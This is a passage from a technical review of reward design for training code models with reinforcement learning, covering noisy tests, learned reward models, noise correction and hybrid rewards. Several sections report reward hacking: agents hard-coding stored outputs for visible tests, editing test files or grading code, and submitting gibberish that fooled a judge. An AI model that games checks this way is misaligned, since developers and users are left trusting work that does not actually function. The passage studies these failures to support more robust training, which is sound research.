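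| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | Gain | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.01 | 38.56 | +1.55 | 39.12 | 43.35 | +4.23 |
| rStarCoder | 35.43 | 36.07 | +0.64 | 38.42 | 40.60 | +2.18 |
| KodCode | 33.54 | 35.26 | +1.72 | 37.73 | 39.44 | +1.71 |

The expected pattern doesn't appear. For the 8B model, the gain is about the same on KodCode as on DeepCoder and smaller on rStarCoder. For the 14B model, the gain shrinks as the tests get weaker.

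The three sets differ in more than test quality, and CodeScaler's results show that the other differences matter. Moving from DeepCoder to KodCode lowered the 8B model's score by 3.5 points when tests provided the reward. With CodeScaler as the reward, the score fell by almost as much, 3.3 points, even though CodeScaler never uses KodCode's tests. For the 14B model, the drop was 1.4 points with tests and 3.9 with CodeScaler. The policy may learn less from KodCode's problems, or CodeScaler may judge them less accurately because it learned from DeepCoder.

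Even if these gains had followed the expected pattern, they wouldn't demonstrate averaging. CodeScaler was trained on DeepCoder's verified tests, so on the other two sets it can apply what it learned from better labels without having to recover a clean signal from noisy ones.

### Reward models with noisy labels

In another experiment, closer to this question, Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on programs from a KodCode run, labelled by KodCode's machine-written tests. They then compared it with the original CodeScaler by using each to train Qwen3-8B-Base on rStarCoder's problems. The original did better on all three benchmarks they report, and they conclude that reward models need high-quality labels.

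They don't compare the second reward model with tests, but their main results include the same base model trained on rStarCoder's own tests, so readers can compare the figures.

| Reward used on rStarCoder's problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 | 21.98 |
| Reward model with KodCode labels | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 | 21.19 |
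| Reward model with DeepCoder labels | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 | 23.73 |

The reward model trained on noisier labels did slightly worse than test rewards on average, while the one trained on verified labels did better. This suggests that CodeScaler's advantage depends on good labels, and that learning from machine-written tests doesn't remove enough of their errors to beat test rewards.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The reward model was trained on labels from KodCode but compared with tests from rStarCoder, which are probably better. It also had to judge problems from a different collection than the one it was trained on. The results come from separate experiments with no repeated runs, and the differences are small. A fairer experiment would use KodCode's problems throughout and compare KodCode's tests, as a reward, with a reward model trained on their results.

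The earlier experiment with looser labels, which counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests, gave a more favourable result. The resulting policy still averaged 37.94, compared with 37.01 for the policy trained on the tests themselves. It scored 5.0 points higher than the test-trained policy on CodeForces and 3.0 points higher on CodeContests, but 4.9 points lower on the easier MBPP problems.

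So a reward model can tolerate some mislabelled examples and still compete with accurate tests. But the labelling errors weren't random. A program that passes 80% of its tests is usually closer to correct than one that passes 10%, so the looser labels still contained useful information.

Plesner and colleagues studied noisy tests and model-based rewards in the same study, but their models were language-model judges that hadn't learned from the noisy results. Gupta and Joshi report a best validation score of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The policy trained with the smaller judge plateaued, whereas inverting up to 15% of groups of test results lowered the best score by no more than two points. Replacing noisy tests with a weak judge can therefore make training worse.

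### Correcting the reward directly

If developers know how often a reward is wrong, they can adjust it without training another model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use a formula from research on learning with mislabelled data:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a failure. A correct program passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1. A wrong program passes 20% of the time and averages 0, so both averages match the rewards that perfect tests would give.

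Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove any change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, so reducing the penalty by the same factor should have nearly the same effect. The order of the programs doesn't change, and a wrong program that passes still gets more reward than a correct one that fails.

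In their code experiment, the errors come from a reward model. They converted the scores of RM-Mistral-7B, a general-purpose reward model, to pass or fail. To estimate its error rates, they ran it on known solutions after adding bugs to half of them. It accepted 53% of the wrong programs and rejected 23.3% of the correct ones, giving a J of about 0.24. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on APPS, a set of programming problems, from 9.01% to 10.50%. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy barely changed, from 8.55% to 8.68%.

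The gains on mathematics were larger, up to 6.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as a regulariser. In a test with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% on grade-school mathematics problems with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones. Qwen3-0.6B never scored higher with corrected rewards than with clean ones in the same test, so Llama's improvement may be specific to that model or due to chance.

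Cai, Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), derive a similar correction and a second one that needs only the false negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck some answers that the main checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that, when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the second correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.8 points. All these experiments used mathematics problems, but the same kind of recheck might catch a correct patch that fails because of an unmentioned function name.

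When J is low, correction magnifies the effect of each remaining error on the update. At a J of 0.1, for example, the rewards for a pass and a failure are 10 points apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) suggests combining correction, which removes the bias, with an average like Romoff and colleagues', which reduces the variance. On CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the combination often led to faster learning or better performance than correction alone, especially when errors were common.

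These formulas assume that every wrong program has the same chance of passing. A real test suite may pass one wrong program every time and never pass another, and a single error rate can't correct for that. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the second method failed even when given the true error rates, because the wrong labels matched the model's typical mistakes.

### Making the tests more tolerant

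Other methods still use execution as a reward but reduce the damage from faulty tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) assumes that machine-written tests will always contain some errors and argues for a more forgiving reward.

Pass-or-fail rewards are particularly sensitive to faulty tests. If 1% of tests reject correct code, about 15% of suites with 16 tests will contain at least one faulty test, and a correct program will get 0 on any of those suites. With partial credit, a program that fails one test in 16 still gets 0.94, and a program that passes half of them gets 0.5.

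Partial credit can't fix tests that are too weak, since the incorrect formula n(n+1)/2 still passes all three Fibonacci assertions. Weak suites need more tests, but developers may not have to repair many of them. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment, fixing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives.

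## How do models exploit each kind of reward?

A weak test suite does more harm once training teaches a policy to write incorrect programs that pass it. This is a form of reward hacking, which can also happen with reward models.

### Passing tests without solving the task

The simplest way to exploit tests is special-casing, where a program stores the expected answers instead of computing them. A Fibonacci function could return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 but fail on every other input. If a policy can write to the files used to grade it, it can also change the tests or the program that reports their results.

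*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far test scores can mislead on large programs. Its 30 tasks for coding agents range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

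Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests were very different. The gap between Claude Code's visible and hidden test results was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched for solutions. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

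In the most extreme case, a C compiler task, the agent wrote a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

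Partial credit in training would likewise wrongly favor the table, giving it a reward of 0.97 and the real compiler 0.53. A strict reward would give both 0. So partial credit reduces the effect of a faulty test, but it can also reward an exploit that would get 0 under a strict reward.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. A more typical failure was a database that could join tables and group rows separately but couldn't do both in one query. It passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the agent may have been unable to build the full database. The gap they measure is therefore better read as an upper limit on hacking. The cause makes little difference for training, because a reward based on the visible tests would reinforce the database either way.

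Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, looked for more explicit cheating on short programming problems, in a setting where models could easily store test answers or edit the test files. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking. A language model that read the solutions detected the unambiguous cases very well, and hidden tests added little. This fits the SpecBench results, because a reader can easily spot a table of stored answers but may not notice that two parts of a database don't work together.

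These two benchmarks test finished agents, so they don't show what training on a hackable reward does. Gupta and Joshi summarise two studies that do. In both, the policy could overwrite the code that graded it. In one, a small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its attempts to hack failed at first and became less common before they began to work. This pattern was most likely when honest solutions rarely earned a reward.

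In the other study, only two of eight models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. Six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of these six then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A policy is therefore more likely to exploit a weakness if it already produces the exploit often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

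### How over-optimisation works

A policy can learn to produce outputs that a reward model overrates, even though there are no test files to overwrite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as optimisation continues. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model provided the preference labels for training smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

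The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

The constant α describes the early gain, and β how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so we can use the formula to calculate the effect of taking more samples. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

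| N | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the best of 60,000 answers is worse on average than the best of eight. A test with N = 8 would miss the problem because average quality peaks at a much larger N. Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further, although the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

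Gao and colleagues separate two causes. The first is noise. If the proxy score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the true score and the error have equal variance, then only half of any increase in the proxy score reflects an increase in the true score. This makes progress slower than it appears, but it can't make the true score fall.

They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. CodeScaler's mistakes may be an example, since the wrong programs it ranked first were 28% longer than the correct ones.

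Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

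### What later work changed

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which train directly on preference pairs. The study used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the possible improvement. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

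√(the smaller of log M and K).

The reasoning is that choosing a good answer is like choosing the largest of many random numbers, so each extra candidate helps less than the last. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going beyond that gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

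None of these studies measured true quality by running code. Their general pattern probably applies to reward models for code, but the peak may occur at a different point. CodeScaler was still improving its policy after 650 updates, so training hadn't clearly reached a peak, if one exists for that reward model and policy.

### Rules and model judges in mathematics

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for R1 because it considered them harder to hack. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared rule-based checkers with model judges on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of formatting. They rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

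Huang and colleagues then used a small language model to review the answers that the rules had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3 on the benchmarks when trained with this combination, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone.

Next, they fine-tuned the small model to be a better judge. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its approvals became more reliable. But after about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped while its true performance fell. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish, which the judge marked correct. The best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6.

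This judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding. Another judge, xVerify, gave its verdict directly. Training against xVerify produced no sign of hacking, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict.

CodeScaler, Themis-RM and SWE-RM may therefore be harder to exploit, since they don't write out any reasoning. But xVerify had a reference answer to compare with, and these three must judge code without one. In SWE-World, by contrast, the agent exploited only the version of the reward model without reasoning, probably because that version was also much less accurate.

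Fine-tuning a judge can have other drawbacks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a general-purpose language model provided a better training reward than models fine-tuned to check answers. It also found that a strong model judge matters most when answers are hard to check with rules.

### Why choosing the best answer is not enough

Shum and colleagues saw a similar mismatch for code in the two early reward models that prompted them to measure calibration. Verifiers A and B improved best-of-N results by 4.7% and 4.5%. When they were used as training rewards, A produced steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

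Best-of-N tests only which answer comes first. Suppose two reward models score the same four patches.

| Patch | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both models give a correct patch the highest score, so they do equally well at best-of-4. But the second model gives both wrong patches higher scores than one of the correct ones. Its average score is 0.65, so GRPO would reinforce the wrong patch that scored 0.8 and discourage the correct one that scored 0.3.

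The AUC (area under the curve) measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first model ranks all four correct-wrong pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. The second ranks two of the four correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. Even the final SWE-RM reached only 0.783 on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder Flash, so it ranked about 22% of pairs incorrectly.

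The verifiers also differed in calibration, with B's expected calibration error about three times as large as A's. To see how this error is calculated, suppose a verifier gives 50 patches a score of 0.9 and 30 of them (60%) work. It gives another 50 a score of 0.2 and five (10%) work. The gaps between score and success rate are 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected calibration error is their average, 0.2.

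Shum and colleagues argue that training needs both a high AUC and good calibration. The case for calibration is weaker because their training method computes advantages as GRPO does. Halving every score would change a reward model's calibration but not its AUC or the advantages. Calibration errors that vary between answers to the same task could still harm training.

Their AUC pools trajectories from all 500 tasks, while training compares attempts at the same task. A reward model could therefore get a fairly high AUC by recognising which tasks are easy, even if it couldn't tell good attempts at a given task from bad ones. An AUC calculated separately for each task would be a better guide to how useful the model is for training.

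The comparison between A and B doesn't isolate either property. Both were trained on 20,000 examples, but A's came from several models attempting tasks from several collections, with two successes for every failure. B's came only from Claude attempting tasks from one collection, with four failures for every success. When Shum and colleagues varied these choices one at a time, each changed the AUC by less than 0.03. Together those changes would explain less than half the gap, so something else about the two models may have contributed.

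### Programs designed to mislead

Paul and colleagues tested reward models more directly by trying to fool them. They altered pairs of correct and incorrect programs with tricks known to mislead automated judges. They also tested re-ranking. For each contest problem, they collected 40 solutions from several language models and measured how well each reward model placed correct solutions in its top ten.

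The table averages their results for C++, Java and Python. The first results column gives accuracy on the ordinary correctness pairs from their benchmark. The last column, from Zhu and colleagues, shows how well Qwen3-8B-Base performed after training on each reward.

| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | Top-ten re-ranking | Misleading pairs | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 97.9% | 82.2% | – |
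| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 95.3% | 73.5% | 38.56 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 95.4% | 73.4% | – |
| CodeScaler-4B | 85.6% | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 80.9% | 90.8% | 62.9% | 35.40 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 33.9% | 62.8% | 33.19 |
| Skywork, 8B | 87.3% | 91.1% | 57.1% | 29.33 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 27.3% | 53.4% | – |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0% | 85.1% | 52.1% | – |

The largest Themis model was right on 81% to 83% of the misleading pairs, depending on the language, while the smallest was close to guessing. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 30 points on misleading pairs but only 17 on ordinary ones.

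Size alone doesn't make a reward model reliable, though. Athene-RM-70B did about as well as CodeScaler-8B on ordinary pairs, but it was near chance on misleading pairs and very poor at re-ranking.

The five reward models with training results rank in the same order by accuracy on misleading pairs as by the performance of the policies they trained. Accuracy on ordinary pairs, re-ranking results and Zhu and colleagues' best-of-8 test don't reproduce that order. For example, Skywork and CodeScaler-8B were almost equal on ordinary pairs but 16 points apart on misleading ones.

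This evidence is only suggestive. Three of the five are versions of CodeScaler, which learned from the same policy's programs, and AceCodeRM's accuracy was almost identical to that of the smallest CodeScaler. CodeScaler's syntax check also helped. Still, it seems better to check resistance to misleading programs before training than ordinary accuracy.

No fixed test can include every trick that a policy might find. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for reasoning steps that withstood deliberate attacks, but a policy still learned to exploit it. A policy may also never exploit a weakness that a test does find. The untrained judge in Huang and colleagues' study accepted 24% of answers made of empty symbols, but their policy never exploited this. They think the policy was too weak to do so. If so, a stronger policy might.

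### Ensembles and bounded scores

One proposed remedy is an ensemble of reward models with a penalty when the models disagree, such as the one Xiong and colleagues describe. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation, but none of the work on code described here has tested an ensemble during training.

Ensembles work only if their members make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading language-model judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. Reward models for code that all learn from the same test results could likewise all miss the bugs those tests miss.

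Another idea is to limit how high a score can go, since a very high score may reflect an exploit. Suppose four programs score 10, 8, 0 and 0. A function that maps scores to between 0 and 1 can turn these into almost exactly 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The policy then gains almost nothing by raising a score from 8 to 10. But if all four programs score between 8 and 10, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the tiny differences between the mapped scores again.

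Bounding scores isn't enough to keep training on code from collapsing. SWE-RM's and verifier B's scores both lie between 0 and 1, but training with verifier B still collapsed. CodeScaler's softplus function sets a lower limit of zero but no upper limit, so it doesn't address very high scores.

### Refreshing the reward model

A reward model can also learn from the policy's newest outputs, so that they no longer fall outside its training data. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve for reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the reward model at k equally spaced points, the final gold score should rise by

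β × d × log k.

Retraining the reward model reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the error from noise. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

The closest test that Gupta and Joshi describe used language-model judges instead of code reward models. Researchers searched for short pieces of text that fooled a judge, then trained the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives during later policy training fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses caused by false positives no longer occurred. But a new search found other text that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining isn't enough.

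Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler on programs from throughout one policy's training run, but did not update it as the next policy changed. Shum and colleagues found that reward models trained on a policy's own trajectories had almost the same AUC on that policy as those trained on Claude's, while training on a mixture of the two raised the AUC by about 0.02. They measured this on fixed policies, so the results don't show what would happen if a policy were learning to exploit the reward.

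### Adding and protecting tests

Adding tests has the most direct evidence in code, but the results are mixed. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents extra visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Extra tests seem to help when an agent could have built the right program but had no incentive to. They can't give an agent an ability it lacks, and they may make a shortcut more attractive.

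Targeted repairs can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure from Rajan's audit repaired 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60. They also describe a study of tool-using agents in which better protection of the grading scripts cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. But protecting the scripts doesn't prevent special-casing, because a program can store the answers to visible tests without touching the grader. Preventing that requires test inputs that the policy can't see or predict.

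## Does combining the two rewards work better than either alone?

Shum and colleagues trained with a hybrid of the two rewards, which did better than either alone. Tests can catch broken code that a reward model overrates, and a reward model can distinguish between programs that get the same test result. *R2E-Gym* had already found that the two have complementary strengths for choosing among finished patches.

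### Four rewards for one agent

Shum and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on recorded agent sessions, then trained the resulting model in four separate runs on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. Each run used 16 rollouts per task and lasted about 100 training steps. Only the reward differed: tests, SWE-RM's score, both together, or the score of a weaker reward model trained on 5,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

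| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | not stated | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Weaker reward model only | not stated | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

For SWE-bench Verified, the paper plots all four runs but gives final scores for only two. The agent trained with SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but did less well in the later stages. On the other four benchmarks, it roughly matched the agent trained with tests.

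The hybrid's lead on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500. On the other benchmarks, it beat the better of the two single rewards by 1.2 to 2.4 points. Five results in the same direction are encouraging, but they all come from the same trained agents, and Shum and colleagues report no repeated runs, so one lucky training run could have raised all five.

With the weaker reward model, the agent scored only half to two-thirds as high as it did with tests alone. That reward model was poorly calibrated, but it also ranked trajectories less accurately and was trained on far less data. It was used only on its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding tests would have prevented the low scores.

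### How the formula works

SWE-RM's score lies between 0 and 1, and the hybrid reward adds it to a fixed amount that depends on the outcome.

| Outcome | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 1 + score | 1 to 2 |
| The agent finishes, but the patch fails | 0 + score | 0 to 1 |
| The agent doesn't finish | −0.5 + score | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A failing patch can never get a higher reward than a passing one, whatever score SWE-RM gives it. For example, a passing patch that scores 0.2 gets a reward of 1.2, while a failing patch that scores 0.9 gets 0.9. An unfinished attempt is penalized but can still get a higher reward than a finished failure, since an unfinished attempt that scores 0.9 gets 0.4 and a finished failure that scores 0.3 gets 0.3.

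The tests therefore determine how passing patches rank against failing ones, but the scores still affect which patches training reinforces. Here is a group of four patches, with advantages calculated as in GRPO.

| Test result | SWE-RM score | Hybrid reward | Advantage, hybrid | Advantage, tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.32 | +1.73 |
| Fail | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.60 | −0.58 |
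| Fail | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.84 | −0.58 |
| Fail | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.08 | −0.58 |

The second patch fails the tests, but the hybrid reward still makes the model more likely to produce it. That helps if the patch is correct and the tests are too strict, as in the pylint task. If the patch only looks correct, training reinforces a mistake that a reward based only on tests would have discouraged.

When the patches in a group all fail or all pass, as on very hard or very easy tasks, the tests add the same amount to each patch's hybrid reward. GRPO subtracts that amount, so the reward model alone determines the update.

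### What happens when the tests are wrong

Under the formula, a correct patch that fails the tests can still get a positive advantage, so the reward model can partly correct a false negative. But a wrong patch that passes always earns at least 1, and no failing patch can earn more than 1.

The reward model can still reduce the harm from a false positive if the policy also writes correct programs that pass. Suppose the reward model scores the correct Fibonacci loop 0.9 and the incorrect n(n+1)/2 formula 0.1. Both pass the three assertions, so tests alone would reward them equally. The hybrid reward is higher for the loop (1.9) than for the formula (1.1).

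Combining the two rewards doesn't help if every program that passes the tests is wrong, because the hybrid reward would still give its highest rewards to wrong programs. Zhang found that every passing program was wrong in 12% of the MBPP groups in which at least one program passed.

The repair also depends on the reward model detecting errors that the tests miss. SWE-RM learned from test results, some of them from the same two collections that supplied the agent's training tasks, so it may miss some of the same errors.

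### Would partial credit do as much?

A hybrid reward is more finely graded than a pass-or-fail result, and that alone might explain the improvement. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) tested a graded reward that needs no reward model, the share of tests passed. It compared this with a pass-or-fail reward by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO using each.

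Partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage shrank as training continued. By the end, the model trained with partial credit was slightly better with one attempt at a problem but worse with many.

If the same is true of coding agents, SWE-RM must have contributed something besides finer grading. But that study used a different model and shorter tasks, and the agent runs lasted only about 100 steps, so a faster start could explain part of the hybrid's lead. Shum and colleagues say the tests-only run levelled off early, which counts against this explanation. They didn't include a run with partial credit.

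### Keeping scores inside narrow bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the reward model less influence. Their method, HERO, was designed for mathematics, where a rule-based checker compares the final answer with a reference. It first divides the answers into those the checker accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set:

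- rejected answers get −α + 2α × position
- accepted answers get 1 − β + 2β × position.

"Position" runs from 0 for the lowest score in the set to 1 for the highest. With α and β both at 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05.

Suppose two accepted answers score 8 and 5, and two rejected ones score 7 and 1. Their rewards are 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, which ordinary GRPO converts to advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. The rejected answer that scored 7 still gets a clearly negative advantage, unlike the highly scored failing patch in the SWE-RM example. But if the checker rejects the whole group, ordinary GRPO divides the tiny reward differences by their standard deviation, which makes the advantages about as large as those in a group with mixed results.

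Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. The table shows its average score on four mathematics benchmarks. The score before reinforcement learning was 48.2.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Half of each | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |

HERO also had the highest average in all three settings with a second model, OctoThinker-8B. When the checker worked well, combining the rewards clearly beat using either one alone. On problems that were hard to check, most of HERO's lead over the checker came from the reward model, which did nearly as well as HERO by itself.

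These results bear on whether reward models help more when the objective is noisy. The reward model trailed the checker by 1.9 points on easy-to-check problems and led it by 7.7 on hard-to-check ones, as we would expect from a regularising effect. However, the researchers chose the "hard-to-check" problems by generating a solution to each and keeping the problems whose solutions the checker rejected. Some of those solutions were probably wrong, so the set mixes problems the checker misjudged with problems that were difficult mathematically. The reward model had also learned from other, checkable problems rather than from this checker's mistakes.

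### Why a simple sum can fail

Tao and colleagues also tried a simple weighted average of the checker's result and the reward model's score, but it gave almost no benefit. The checker alone averaged 58.3 across the four benchmarks, while the mixed reward averaged 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker.

SWE-RM's formula is also a simple sum, apart from the penalty for not finishing, but its scores can't exceed 1. The mathematics reward model has no such limit and gave more than 60% of correct answers in one sample a score of 7 or higher. Without rescaling, scores that large would far outweigh a checker's reward of 1, and rejected answers could easily outrank accepted ones. This may be why the sum worked for SWE-RM but not for the mathematics reward model.

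Most of HERO's benefit came from grading the rejected answers. Grading only these answers raised the average from 59.4 to 61.4 on the four benchmarks, and from 62.2 to 68.4 on a benchmark of hard-to-check problems. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely. This raised the average from 60.8 to 62.0. The published formula multiplies every reward for a prompt by the same number. Ordinary GRPO would cancel that number when it divides by the standard deviation, so the weight can matter only if the training code skips that division or applies the weight afterwards.

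Constraining the reward model with the checker mattered most on hard-to-check problems. In one run with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% to below 20%, and then close to zero by step 150. The much better scores in the table presumably come from checkpoints saved before such a collapse.

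HERO may work less well for code. In a sample of 750 answers, one of the mathematics checkers accepted no wrong answers and missed about a third of the correct ones. A narrow band is safe when the answers a checker accepts are so reliably correct. Test suites, however, accept some wrong programs, and HERO would always give those programs a higher reward than any program that fails the tests.

### Letting a model choose the test

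Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use a learned model to find tests instead of scoring programs. A program is correct only if it passes every possible test, which nobody can run. RLAC therefore trains a critic, a second language model, to find the one test that a program is most likely to fail:

1. The policy writes several programs for a problem.
2. The critic reads each program and proposes a test.
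3. An external validator checks whether the program passes.
4. The policy gets a reward of 1 if the program passes, and the critic gets 1 if its test is valid and the program fails.
5. DPO updates both models, using passing and failing programs as pairs for the policy, and successful and unsuccessful tests as pairs for the critic.

For the n(n+1)/2 program, a good critic would propose the input n = 2, where the program returns 3 instead of 1. The critic can't reward a program for looking convincing. But if the critic misses a bug, the program passes, so a weak critic produces false positives.

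The experiments used the AceCoder problems and compared RLAC with the two rewards that Zeng and colleagues had tested. The table shows the average of nine benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM | Tests | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

RLAC scored 0.9 and 0.7 points higher than the test reward, although it trained on only 2,000 problems while the other methods used about 22,000. The AceCodeRM and test averages match those Zeng and colleagues published, so they probably come from the earlier runs. If so, the methods differ in training algorithm as well as reward, and the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

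The starting scores also differ between the two papers. Before training, the base model scored 61.6 on HumanEval in Zeng and colleagues' paper and 83.5 in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' paper. AceCodeRM raised the model's average by 4.7 points with the lower starting score but seems to lower it by 1.7 points with the higher one.

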